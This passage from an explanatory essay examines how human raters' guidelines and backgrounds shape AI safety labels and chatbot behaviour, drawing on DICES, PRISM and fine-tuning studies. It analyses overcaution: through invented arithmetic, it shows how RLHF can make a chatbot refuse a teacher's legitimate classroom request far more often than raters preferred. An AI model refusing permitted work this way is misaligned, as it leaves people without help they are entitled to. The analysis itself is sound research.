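Labs also control which tasks a rater may decline. OpenAI generally told InstructGPT's raters to skip evaluations that required expertise they lacked. Google's outsourcing firm GlobalLogic had a similar rule for people rating Gemini, but in December 2024 it reportedly told them to stop skipping such prompts, rate the parts they understood, and add a note about what they didn't know. Raters could still skip harmful content that required a special consent form. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check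 Gemini's AI answers* quotes a contractor who had thought the point of skipping was to pass the task to someone better qualified. Google replied that raters also judge style and format, and that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms.

Strict instructions can also make raters give answers they believe are wrong. Joan Kinyua of the Data Labelers Association said in *AISW #105*, a newsletter interview, that tasks sometimes came with assumptions that didn't fit Kenya. For example, photos or videos of protests might come with a framing that suggested the country was unsafe. Many Kenyans would see the same protests as people acting on legitimate grievances, but workers had to follow the instructions.

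Kinyua was speaking generally and did not name a client, so it is unclear how often this happened or whether any of these labels reached a chatbot. She also worked on a Kiswahili language model, choosing the answers that best fitted her prompts, and says that project relied heavily on her judgement. A worker's influence can therefore vary greatly between tasks.

### Whether strict guidelines make background irrelevant

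One argument for strict guidelines is that it no longer matters who the raters are if the rules cover the case, every rater understands them, and audits catch mistakes. A Kenyan and an American would then give the same label for the same reason. Röttger and colleagues got 94% agreement using detailed guidelines, which supports this argument, at least for fairly simple yes-or-no labels.

Even when the rules have gaps, raters' backgrounds could have only a small effect on the overall results. Suppose, for illustration, that the guidelines settle 90% of texts, and two groups of raters differ by 30 percentage points in how often they flag the rest. Their overall rates would differ by only three points. The difference could be larger depending on how labs choose texts. OpenAI deliberately sent its raters some of the texts its classifier was least certain about. If the guidelines settled only half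 of those, the same disagreement over the rest would produce a 15-point difference across them. The guidelines probably leave many of these texts to the rater's judgement, though not all.

Röttger and colleagues point out that raters also need enough time to look things up, and that the guidelines for Facebook's moderators, leaked in 2021, ran to 300 pages. A worker with two minutes per passage can't consult a document that long for every doubtful case, and will have to rely on memory or instinct.

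The main objection to the defender's argument is that the people who write detailed guidelines have backgrounds of their own. Markov and colleagues acknowledge that much of OpenAI's moderation data came from a US-centred context and that the company designed its taxonomy to fit that data. When an auditor uses this taxonomy to correct a worker in Nairobi, the labels become more consistent but also closer to American norms. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) similarly argues that decisions made before labelling starts determine what counts as the truth.

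People who write rating guidelines can correct for some cultural assumptions. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters not to assume that "football" means American football or that "the president" is the American one. It is harder for guideline writers to correct assumptions they don't know they have. Röttger and colleagues warn that guidelines can ignore minority views if the people who hold those views have no part in choosing which belief the guidelines prescribe.

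Outsourcing firms may have little power to object. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020) draws on several weeks of fieldwork at two companies that labelled images. It found that briefings, guidelines and quality control all served to meet the demands of clients and the market. Kinyua's account of having to follow instructions she thought were wrong is similar, although labelling images is different work from judging chatbot answers.

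On this view, strict rules do limit raters' influence, so anyone looking for cultural bias should examine the people who wrote the rules. If the company publishes its rules, outsiders can at least see and dispute the choices behind them.

Labels rarely show whether a rater was applying a guideline or their own view. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) reports that raters usually don't record which guideline they relied on, and proposes that they record it for every label. *Label from Somewhere* (2026) finds that projects seldom ask raters to explain how their social position shaped a particular judgement.

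Written justifications don't necessarily show a rater's own reasons. In *I Work in Hollywood*, a rater describes being told to copy them word for word from the scoring guide. If four raters in ten flagged the teacher's lesson and pasted in the same sentence about protecting children, the lab couldn't tell whether they had overlooked the exception for education or disagreed with it.

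## Do raters from different backgrounds judge different things inappropriate?

Two raters can disagree when the guidelines leave a case open. Ordinary training data rarely shows whether their backgrounds contributed to the disagreement, because only a few people judge each item. To find out, researchers have run studies in which many people of known age, gender, ethnicity or nationality judge the same material. Groups differ on average in these studies, but individuals within a group usually differ much more, and the size of a group difference depends heavily on what people are judging.

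### Many raters, the same conversations

The most detailed public ratings of chatbot replies come from Google. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes two collections of conversations in which people tried to provoke an early Google chatbot into saying something undesirable. Raters judged the chatbot's last reply in each conversation. For the first collection, 173 people in India and the United States rated 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings for each. The researchers later removed 13 of them for poor-quality work. For the second, 123 people in the United States each rated all 350 conversations. The researchers removed 19 of them, leaving 104, for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label.

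DICES defines "unsafe" broadly. Raters of the 350 conversations answered 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of policy, and a "yes" to any of them made the reply unsafe. A reply could therefore count as unsafe because it promoted a brand or took sides in a controversy. This means DICES measures what people think a company's chatbot should not say, not only what they think is dangerous. About 60% of the 36,400 ratings were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

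*The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023), by an overlapping team including Aroyo and Prabhakaran, analysed ratings of the 990 conversations. Raters split almost evenly on roughly a quarter of them, with 15 to 25 people on each side. Three to five raters, the usual number, can easily miss such a split. If 40% of all possible raters would flag a reply, a majority of three chosen at random would flag it about 35% of the time. Two small teams with identical backgrounds will often produce different labels by chance, so a study needs many raters per reply to detect a real difference between groups.

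### Differences between countries

The main published result on India and the United States is that Indian raters disagreed with one another more, on average, than American raters did. For each reply, the researchers turned a rater's answers to 24 safety questions into a string of 72 ones and zeros, with three places per question (for unsafe, safe and unsure). They then calculated the Hamming distance between pairs of raters, which is the share of places where their strings differ. It averaged 0.0297 among American raters and 0.0644 among Indian raters.

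When two raters disagree on one question, their answers differ in two of the 72 places. For a typical reply, two American raters therefore disagreed on about one of the 24 questions, and two Indian raters on slightly more than two. Aroyo and colleagues did not report which country's raters called more replies unsafe. The greater disagreement among Indian raters could mean that they flagged more, that they flagged different things, or that some paid less attention.

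How the project found its raters may also explain part of the gap between the countries. The raters came from two rating platforms, and Indians from the first (0.0454) disagreed with one another about as little as Americans from the second (0.0433).

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) combined both DICES collections. Its rough estimates suggest that South Asian raters were more likely than White raters to call a reply unsafe. In the first round of ratings, which included people in India, the estimated chance was 11% for a South Asian rater and 7% for a White rater. In the collection of 350, which contained more harmful replies, the estimates were 63% and 13%.

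Everyone who rated the 350 conversations lived in the United States, so that second, much larger gap can't be treated as a difference between India and America. It also depends on very few people, since only 21 of the 104 raters were Asian and some of those were East Asian.

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found no significant difference between German and American ratings on any of five measures: toxicity, stereotyping, helpfulness, emotional awareness, and sensitivity and openness. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the two countries through Prolific, a website for research participants. Each person rated five answers to prompts about gender, from a pool of 1,761 answers. The answers came from a model without safety filtering, which the researchers sometimes told to answer with empathy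 or as someone who believes in patriarchy. Both countries are rich and Western, so the result is little guide to how a rater in Nairobi would compare with one in San Francisco.

This research includes very few African raters. The nearest recent evidence is from *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026), which compared how four small open models and human raters labelled social media posts and comments. All four models diverged systematically from raters in Sub-Saharan Africa. This suggests that those raters judge differently from the people whose views the models reflect, but it does not show whether they are stricter or more lenient. There is still no good evidence on whether people like the Sama workers would have labelled text differently from Americans who had the same instructions.

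### One reply about lynching

In one of the 350 conversations, the user suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user got back. Of the 104 raters, 61 called the reply unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Among the 25 White raters, 36% called it unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that generations of racist violence have made Black Americans more sensitive to the subject.

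These percentages correspond to nine White and 16 Black raters who called the reply unsafe. Of the other 56 raters, 36 (64%) also did. The history of lynching helps explain why Black raters objected, but their rate was close to that of the other raters. The more unusual result is that most White raters didn't object.

A single reply is weak evidence, though. With groups this small, a gap this wide would probably appear by chance in several of the 350 conversations, and the researchers chose this one to illustrate their point. It is also untypical in another way. Older raters flagged this reply more often than the youngest ones did (67% against 55%), while across the whole dataset younger raters flagged more. (One passage in the paper has the overall age pattern the wrong way round, but its tables and discussion agree.)

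### Why the analysis needs a multilevel model

The 36,400 ratings of those conversations come from only 104 people. One very strict rater adds hundreds of "unsafe" ratings to the totals for their age group, gender and ethnicity. An ordinary regression would treat each of these ratings as independent evidence, making the differences between groups look much more certain than they are.

A multilevel model avoids this by giving each rater and each conversation an adjustment of its own. In simplified form, the model Homan and colleagues used is

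$$z_{ij} = \alpha + \alpha_i + \gamma_j + \beta_1 X_{i1} + \dots + \beta_k X_{ik} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here z is how unsafe rater i finds reply j, α is the overall starting level, α_i is the rater's personal strictness, and γ_j is how objectionable people in general find the reply. Each X is 1 if the rater belongs to a particular group and 0 if not, each β is the effect of belonging to that group, and ε is random variation. The rater answers "safe", "unsure" or "unsafe" depending on how high z is.

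The effect of one attribute can also depend on another. Women flagged more replies than men did among White and South Asian raters, but fewer among East Asian raters. An average over all women would partly hide both patterns. To allow for such differences, the model can include a variable that is 1 only for East Asian women, for example.

These combined estimates rest on small groups, as the data included just 24 East Asian raters and ten Indigenous ones. Indigenous raters seemed particularly sensitive to severity. Their estimated chance of calling a reply unsafe rose from 20% for replies that experts considered benign to 53% for extreme ones, while for White raters it rose by 11 points.

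Homan and colleagues also describe Indigenous raters without a college education as about three times as likely as comparable White raters to flag a reply. But the plausible range runs from 0.8 to nearly 16 times, so the result is compatible with no difference. Including combinations of attributes barely improved the model's predictions overall.

### Gender, ethnicity and politics

Ali and colleagues' main result is that men rated answers 18% less toxic than women did, measured in odds rather than scores. If half of the women agreed that an answer was toxic, about 45% of comparable men would. Men's odds of seeing stereotyping were also 21% lower.

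The paper's abstract reports that conservatives rated answers 27.9% higher than liberals did for emotional awareness, but the full regression tables give 27.1% for emotional awareness and 27.9% for sensitivity and openness. Both figures are again differences in odds. The mix-up hardly affects the size of the result, but it could make readers overlook that the two groups differed on two measures of how considerate the answers were. Conservatives and liberals did not differ significantly on toxicity.

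The results for ethnicity are similar. Black raters' odds of giving a higher rating were 44% higher than White raters' for emotional awareness and 58% higher for sensitivity, but the two groups' toxicity ratings were almost identical. Raters evidently treated these as separate qualities, because they also judged about a fifth of the answers they found emotionally aware to be toxic.

With 14 comparisons on each of five measures, some differences could be due to chance. But Ali and colleagues report seven significant differences, and chance alone would produce fewer than one, on average, at that level of significance. The differences are probably real, though modest.

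Ethnic groups differed more in their ratings of images. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024), in *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*, had 630 people judge about 1,000 AI-generated images together with the prompts used to generate them. The raters came in roughly equal numbers from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. They scored each image from 0 (not harmful) to 4, once for how harmful they found it and once for how harmful they thought other people would find it.

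| Raters | Average harm to themselves | Average harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| South Asian | 1.04 | 1.36 |
| East Asian | 0.91 | 1.24 |
| Latine | 0.90 | 1.32 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 |
| Gen Z | 0.97 | 1.28 |
| Millennial | 0.96 | 1.30 |
| Gen X | 0.96 | 1.27 |

Another way to measure these gaps is to compare one randomly chosen score from each group. A woman's score is higher than a man's about 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. For a Black and a White rater, the figure is 57%. For the youngest and oldest age groups it is 50.3%, which is almost no difference, although the paper lists greater sensitivity among Gen Z raters as a key finding.

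When the question asked raters to think about other people, the gap between women and men fell from 0.23 to 0.09 points, the gap between Black and White raters fell from 0.43 to 0.20, and every group gave higher scores. An instruction like OpenAI's, to allow for what "some people" might consider toxic, may therefore bring groups' ratings closer together but also lead raters to flag more.

### When safety experts disagree with everyone else

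Experts who write Google's rating guidelines and oversee its safety evaluations also labelled the 350 DICES conversations. One expert labelled each conversation and a group of five checked the label. The experts were much stricter than the diverse raters. Their label differed from the raters' majority view on 34% of the conversations. On 30% the expert said unsafe and the majority said safe, and on 4% it was the reverse.

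The gap between the experts and the public may exist partly because the experts knew the policies better. An ordinary rater could easily see nothing wrong with a chatbot recommending a product. If the gap is partly due to training, hiring raters from more countries would not close it.

For images, the pattern was reversed. Rastogi and colleagues found that in 25% of cases, most of the experts, who were professional raters trained in safety policy, had judged an image safe while the diverse raters found it unsafe. Many of these cases involved stereotypes. One woman, for example, objected to an image that showed a secretary as a woman in pointed heels with her skirt pulled up. The researchers suggest that the safety policies may have gaps in how they cover bias.

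This contrast between text and images is less striking given how the researchers chose the images. The full collection came from a public challenge, in which people submitted images they considered unsafe and five experts checked each one. Rastogi and colleagues gave priority to images on which the experts disagreed with one another or with the submitter. Images that at most two of the five experts had called unsafe made up 47% of the full collection but 76% of the study's sample. The selection therefore gave the diverse raters many more chances to be stricter than the experts.

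The scoring had the same effect, because the researchers used the higher of each rater's two harm scores. The diverse raters may still have noticed stereotypes that the experts missed, but the 25% is not an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use. The researchers also had no information on the experts' backgrounds, so they couldn't separate the effect of training from that of nationality or ethnicity.

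### Which topics divide raters most

The diverse image raters and the experts disagreed most about bias and stereotyping. They disagreed less about sexual and violent images, and their disagreements about violence often arose because the experts saw a problem that the raters didn't.

Research on text suggests a similar pattern. Homan and colleagues describe work by Maarten Sap and others in which raters' backgrounds and beliefs correlated with how often they flagged anti-Black social media posts. The link was weaker for posts that were merely vulgar and for posts in African American English. Groups seem to disagree most when the material concerns a group that only some of the raters belong to, as with the reply about lynching.

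This is only a tendency. All of Ali and colleagues' prompts concerned gender, yet the gap between men and women was small. The lower disagreement about sexual images also doesn't show that people everywhere agree about sexual content. That category included mild prompts such as "woman in maid outfit", and agreement about these may not extend to more serious cases.

### Disagreement within groups

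If background strongly determined what people found inappropriate, members of the same group should mostly agree with one another. They don't. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity within each group using Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement among raters with what chance would produce:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. As with Fleiss' kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Unlike a simple percentage, alpha can treat scores of 1 and 5 as a more serious disagreement than 3 and 4, and it works when different people rate different items.

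| Group | Alpha for toxicity |
|---|---|
| Black | 0.44 |
| Liberal | 0.39 |
| Women | 0.38 |
| Men | 0.38 |
| White | 0.35 |
| Conservative | 0.33 |

An alpha of 0.38 means that women disagreed with each other 62% as much as they would have if their scores had been shuffled at random, and so did men. Neither group therefore had a shared standard of toxicity that could differ from the other's. Across all the dimensions, raters gave different scores in about 85% of cases, even though only about three people rated each answer.

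Agreement was even lower in the image study, averaging 0.25 on a similar scale. The study also reported a group association index, which divides agreement within a group by agreement between its members and outsiders. An index of 1 means that members agree with each other as much as they agree with outsiders. Men scored 0.98, women 1.04 and White raters 1.06. Black raters, at 1.12, were the only broad group to stand out clearly after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

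Some narrower groups were more cohesive. The index was 1.38 for Black Gen Z raters and 1.29 for Black millennials, the two highest values in the study. This is good evidence that some groups share a perspective and that broad categories can hide it. But most groups in the study showed much weaker cohesion, so the result doesn't justify assuming that every combination of age and ethnicity has its own view.

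Which group of raters agrees most can depend on the measure. In the DICES data, Latine raters scored highest on a standard measure of reliability, while White raters had the largest share of people who chose the most popular answer.

Some disagreement comes from raters' inconsistency rather than differences of opinion. Nineteen people rated the 990 conversations in both rounds, four months apart. Eleven of these people contradicted their own earlier answers at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times. If people rate the same conversation differently at different times, no description of their background could predict their ratings perfectly. Some may have changed their minds or become more careful, but others were probably tired or answering without much thought.

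### Why a group is a poor guide to a person

The multilevel model allows a comparison between the effects of background and personal strictness. After adjusting for ethnicity, gender, age and education, Homan and colleagues' main model still estimated the standard deviation of raters' strictness at about 0.81 on the z scale. Their table gives the exponential of this figure, 2.246. They call the effects in the table odds ratios, but the model is a probit model, which converts z into probabilities using the bell-shaped normal curve.

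White raters of the 350 conversations had an estimated 13% chance of calling a reply unsafe. On the normal curve, a White rater one standard deviation stricter would have a chance of about 38%, and one who was one standard deviation more lenient would have a chance of about 3%. About a third of White raters would fall outside that range. Knowing that a rater is White therefore does little to predict whether they will flag a particular reply.

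In a version of the model without background information, the standard deviation was 0.85, which suggests that background explained very little of the variation in strictness. The comparison is rough because 44 raters did not state their ethnicity and the fuller model probably leaves them out.

Asking a model to predict a group's views can also make its predictions less accurate. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) asked 23 open models to judge how offensive, polite or intimate a text was, and compared the results with the ratings of real people. Without further instructions, the models came closest to White and college-educated raters. Telling the models to answer as a member of a particular group tended to move their ratings towards the real ratings of majority groups and away from those of minority groups, especially on offensiveness.

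In one example, four women and four men rated a Reddit comment that attacked politicians for telling women what to do with their bodies. The scale ran from 1 (not offensive at all) to 5 (very offensive). The men all chose 2 or 3, while two of the women chose 1, one chose 3 and one chose 5. The two groups had the same average, although the women were much more divided. When the researchers told the model Llama 70B to answer as a woman, it gave "not offensive at all" a probability of 84%. That left only 16% for the other ratings, which half of the women had chosen. A lab that lacks raters from some group can't safely replace them with an AI grader told to answer as a member of that group.

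Occhipinti and colleagues also cite two 2025 studies that found that a rater's own past ratings or stated values predict their judgements better than demographic labels do. This makes sense if demographics matter mainly because they are associated with certain experiences and beliefs. A Black rater and a White rater may judge content about lynching differently because of what their families lived through, which a survey's race category reflects only indirectly.

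Raters' experience can also affect their judgments in unexpected ways. Homan and colleagues describe a study by Deepak Kumar and others in which 17,280 people rated social media posts. LGBTQ+ raters were more likely than others to call a post toxic. But people who often saw toxic posts aimed at others were less likely to do so, perhaps because they had got used to such posts or had a higher standard for what counted as serious.

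Average differences between groups still matter because labs collect ratings in bulk, even though the gap between men and women in Ali and colleagues' study is of little use for predicting one person's rating. If 50% of women and 45% of men would call a certain kind of answer toxic, an all-male team labelling 10,000 such answers would flag about 500 fewer than an all-female team.

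## Whether differences between raters reach the model

When groups of raters disagree, training can shrink the difference, preserve it or make it much larger, depending on how the lab combines the labels and how hard it pushes the chatbot towards high-scoring answers. A simple invented example can show the arithmetic, and a few researchers have tested the effect on models by training them on different people's feedback.

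### One request, two groups of raters

Suppose the teacher who wanted a lesson on grooming also asks for examples of the messages an abuser might send, so that pupils can recognise them. Raters choose between an answer with a few mild examples and a polite refusal, and the guidelines don't cover the case. In group A, 70% of raters prefer the refusal, compared with 36% in group B. This gap is wider than most gaps that researchers have measured, which makes the effects easier to see.

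If the lab pools everyone's votes and goes with the majority, the result depends on the mix of raters. When group A makes up a share *a* of the team, the expected share of votes for refusal is

$$0.70a + 0.36(1-a)$$

The refusal's average share of the votes passes 50% when *a* is 0.14/0.34, or about 41%. In a team of 100 with 41 raters from group A, the refusal would get slightly under half of the votes on average. Replacing one rater from group B with one from group A would give it a narrow majority, although no rater had changed their mind.

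Labs rarely ask 100 people about one answer. With three raters, the refusal wins if at least two of them choose it. If each rater prefers refusal with probability p, the chance of this is

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

The chance that a majority votes "inappropriate" is 78% for three raters from group A and 30% for three from group B. Majority voting moves both groups further from an even split because it discards the minority vote. The two groups' opinions differed by 34 percentage points, but their labels differ by about 49.

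A lab can also skip the vote and train on every individual choice, as OpenAI mostly did for InstructGPT. The reward for the refusal minus the reward for the helpful answer is then the log odds that a rater will prefer the refusal, which is 0.85 for group A and −0.58 for group B. A negative value means that the helpful answer scores higher. At this stage training has neither lost nor exaggerated the difference between the groups, because the two values can be converted back into the shares that prefer the refusal, 70% and 36%.

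### Why training can widen the gap

The exaggeration can come in the reinforcement learning step, when the chatbot learns to maximise its score minus a penalty for drifting from the earlier model. If only two answers are possible, the best balance between score and penalty has an exact solution:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{q}{1-q}\; e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

Here p is the probability that the trained chatbot refuses, q is the probability that the earlier model refused, Δ is the reward gap and β is the penalty weight. If the earlier model refused half the time, the first fraction on the right equals 1. Dividing by a penalty weight of 0.5 doubles the reward gap. Group A's chatbot then has odds of about 5.4 to 1 of refusing, which means it refuses 84% of the time. Group B's chatbot refuses 24% of the time.

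| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who prefer the refusal | 70% | 36% |
| "Refuse" labels after a vote of three raters | 78% | 30% |
| Refusals by a chatbot trained on individual choices | 84% | 24% |
| Refusals by a chatbot trained on the results of votes | 93% | 15% |

The reward model records how divided the raters were, but the chatbot is trained to score well, and group A's reward model always scores the refusal higher. Only the penalty stops the chatbot from always refusing. With a weight of 1, the chatbot would refuse as often as the raters preferred. With a weight of 2, the gap would narrow to 60% against 43%. OpenAI used the penalty to stop InstructGPT from exploiting the reward model's mistakes, and had no particular reason to pick a weight that would reproduce the raters' split.

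Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, describe the extreme case. If 51% of raters prefer one answer and the lab uses no penalty, the best-scoring chatbot gives that answer every time, and the preferences of the other 49% are not reflected in what it says. They call this kind of outcome preference collapse, and it can happen even when the reward model's scores represent the raters' preferences perfectly.

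A cautious starting model can also hide much of the effect of hiring different raters. If the starting model already refused this request 90% of the time, group B's chatbot would still refuse 74% of the time after training, although only 36% of its raters wanted that. Group A's would refuse 98% of the time. The two chatbots would then differ by less than their raters do.

The effect is smaller when the difference between groups is more realistic. For example, 50% of one group and 45% of the other might prefer the refusal, a gap like the one between women and men in Ali and colleagues' toxicity ratings. With a penalty weight of 0.5 and a model that initially refuses half the time, the resulting refusal rates would be 50% and 40%, still twice the original difference. The calculation also assumes that the reward model learns the raters' view of this exact request, but in practice it has to generalise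 from thousands of others.

### Models trained on one group's feedback

Ali and colleagues then tested whether differences between groups of raters carry over to the trained model. They fine-tuned seven models, with between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters, on ratings from women or men, liberals or conservatives, and White or Black participants. The two groups in each comparison supplied the same number of ratings. The researchers used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the fine-tuned models' answers.

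Models trained on women's feedback scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' feedback scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives', and models trained on White raters' feedback scored 0.046 higher than models trained on Black raters'. These effects are statistically significant but small, at roughly three to five percentage points. They were also limited to the quality that the raters had judged. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings made no significant difference to emotional awareness.

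The toxicity result is expected, because the women had rated the same answers as more toxic. The results for emotional awareness are harder to interpret. Conservative and Black participants had given higher ratings for it, yet the models trained on their feedback scored lower. Perhaps models trained on feedback from more lenient raters learn to give less emotionally aware answers. GPT-4o-mini's scoring may also have favoured some groups. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but its scores could still match some groups' idea of emotional awareness better than others'. Occhipinti and colleagues found that the ratings of the models they tested were closest to those of White and college-educated raters. If the same is true of GPT-4o-mini, it would give higher scores to models trained on White raters' preferences.

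These comparisons also replace one group of raters entirely with another, which a change of vendor would rarely do. If the effect is proportional to the share of women, raising that share from 40% to 60% would lower the toxicity score by only about 0.007.

How the researchers handled disagreement made a bigger difference. They trained models on the toxicity ratings in five ways and compared each with the same models before training:

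| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| The average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| The majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating for each answer | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.084 more than taking the majority did, which is more than twice the difference between women's and men's feedback. Part of the advantage could come from having more data, since the 5,475 toxicity ratings of 1,761 answers provide about three times as many examples as one rating per answer would. But averaging also leaves one rating per answer, and it worked almost as well as keeping every rating, so the ratings that a majority vote discards seem to contain useful information, such as how strongly the minority objected. Raters agreed completely on only about 15% of answers,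 which helps explain why the last method did so badly.

Other technical choices also mattered. Reducing the five-point scale to yes or no weakened the effect from −0.242 to −0.198. When the researchers trained for both lower toxicity and higher emotional awareness, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159, while GRPO, a competing method, lowered it by only 0.020. The choice between these methods could change the model more than the choice between male and female raters.

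This is the most direct evidence that a group's judgements can affect a model's behaviour, but the experiment differed from commercial chatbot training in several ways. The models were small, and all the prompts concerned gender, where a rater's own gender might matter more than usual. The raters lived in the United States or Germany and worked from short definitions, without the detailed guidelines that labs use to suppress personal opinion. Ali and colleagues also measured toxicity and emotional awareness, not refusals. A model can become less toxic by answering more carefully or by refusing more often, and only the first would help the teacher.

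### InstructGPT's check on new raters

OpenAI had earlier tested whether InstructGPT's reward model had just learned the quirks of the people who trained it. Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and used these models to predict the choices of the fifth, leaving out each group in turn. The models predicted the unseen raters' choices correctly 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the raters they had learned from.

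Guessing between two answers would be right half the time. The reward models beat chance by 22.4 percentage points with familiar raters and by 19.6 with new ones, so they lost about an eighth of their advantage. Most of what they had learned therefore applied to other people on the team, and a rater with very unusual taste would have had little chance of imposing it on the whole model.

The result is much weaker evidence about background. All five groups came from the same vendors, had passed the same screening test and followed the same instructions. Unless OpenAI divided them by nationality, each group probably contained a similar mix of Filipinos, Bangladeshis and Americans. If the Filipino raters shared a dislike of some kind of answer, the reward model could have learned it from the four training groups and correctly predicted it in the fifth, which would make the model look better at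 predicting new raters. A harder test would be to train on raters from Manila and predict the choices of raters in Nairobi or Ohio.

Sensitive requests were also a small part of the data, so two groups could have disagreed sharply about refusals without changing the overall figure much.

The unscreened raters OpenAI recruited for evaluation also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original raters did. But GPT-3 often failed to follow instructions at all, and people who disagree strongly about refusals could still agree that a relevant answer is better than an irrelevant one. Ouyang and colleagues called this an initial study and said more work was needed on broader groups and on questions where people disagree.

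### Did African raters teach ChatGPT to "delve"?

The best-known claim that raters' background changed a chatbot is about vocabulary. In spring 2024, people noticed that ChatGPT used the word "delve" unusually often, and that the word had become far more common in medical research papers. Hern (2024) argued in a Guardian column, *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*, that the word is much more frequent in Nigerian business English than in British or American English, and that African workers had passed it on to the chatbot.

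Hern gave no figures for Nigerian usage, and the column's link between the workers and ChatGPT's style is weak. Its example of outsourced feedback is Mophat Okinyi's petition to the Kenyan parliament, but Okinyi labelled abusive passages and did not write or rank answers. OpenAI's survey of InstructGPT's raters apparently included only one African. OpenAI has said little about who later rated ChatGPT's answers, so some of those raters may have been African.

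In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) identified 21 words that had suddenly become common in medical abstracts and that ChatGPT overused when it wrote abstracts. "Delves" appeared about 183 times per million words in ChatGPT's abstracts, compared with 0.3 times in the medical literature. They then searched the International Corpus of English, which has samples from different countries, and found no variety in which these words were especially common.

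This is weak evidence against Hern's explanation, because the samples for most varieties contain only about a million words each. "Delve" appears roughly once per million words on Wikipedia, so a national sample might contain it once or twice, or not at all. Even if Nigerians used the word three times as often as the British, the difference could easily fail to show up in samples this small. Hern was also writing specifically about business English.

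There is better evidence that human feedback of some kind was involved. Juzek and Ward measured how well two versions of Meta's Llama 2 model predicted human-written abstracts and ChatGPT's rewrites of them. The base version predicted both about equally well, but the chat version, which Meta had fine-tuned and trained with RLHF, predicted ChatGPT's text clearly better. This suggests that the overused words come from the later stages of training, but the comparison can't separate the effect of raters' preferences from that of the example answers used in fine-tuning.

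They also asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the suspicious words. Participants had no significant preference overall, but when "delve" was in the first sentence, they chose the version without these words about 58% of the time, possibly because they had come to associate the word with AI.

A larger follow-up produced a clearer result. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, 90% of them from Africa, to resemble the raters that technology companies often hire. Participants compared pairs of abstracts of similar length, one version with many words that Llama used more after its later training, such as "nuanced", and the other with few. After the researchers excluded nearly half of the participants, mostly for failing attention checks, the rest chose the version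 with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

A preference this slight would not show in any one person's work, but it can have a noticeable effect on a chatbot when many raters share it. In the simplified model above, a 52.4% preference and a penalty weight of 0.1 would produce a chatbot that chose the wordier style about 72% of the time.

The experiment still can't show that *African* English was responsible. It had no comparison group of people from Britain or America, who might have liked the same words just as much. The researchers had also removed "delve", the word that started the dispute, from the abstracts because people already associated it with AI. Juzek and Ward suggest that age could matter, since raters tend to be young and most of the overused words were already spreading before ChatGPT. Or hurried raters may take sophisticated words as a sign of quality, in which case the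 cause would be working conditions rather than dialect.

Even if raters pass on their taste in vocabulary to the model, they may not pass on their views about refusals to the same extent. Labs write detailed rules about sexual content and violence and check whether raters follow them, but guidelines are unlikely to say whether a chatbot may use the word "delve", so raters can follow their own taste.

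### Asking more people, and different people

Some researchers want to address the problem at the start by collecting feedback from a much wider group. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Participants chose their own topics, and the researchers encouraged them to discuss personal values or controversial issues. The dataset links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it, so others can study whose preferences a model follows.

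Different groups of people ranked the models differently. One version of Mistral ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, and one version of Llama ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia. Some of these differences could be due to chance, because even random samples of 100 people ranked the best models quite differently.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated what happens when a small panel picks one model for everybody. Panels of 10 people were more likely than panels of 100 to choose a model that others disliked. Panels of 100 White Americans chose models that suited the American population as a whole but left people who weren't White worse off. A representative panel can avoid some bad choices, but most people would still have preferred a different model, since even the most popular one in the American sample had only a 45% chance of being someone's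 favourite out of four.

Participants also tended to give refusals lower ratings. If labs trained a chatbot only on these ratings, it might refuse less often, even when refusing would protect someone other than the user.

The main objection to PRISM is that its 1,500 participants are still not very representative. They were English-speaking crowdworkers, and the sample leans towards White, Western and educated people. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge this, and also call the participation "thin" because people who give feedback usually have no share in the resulting profits.

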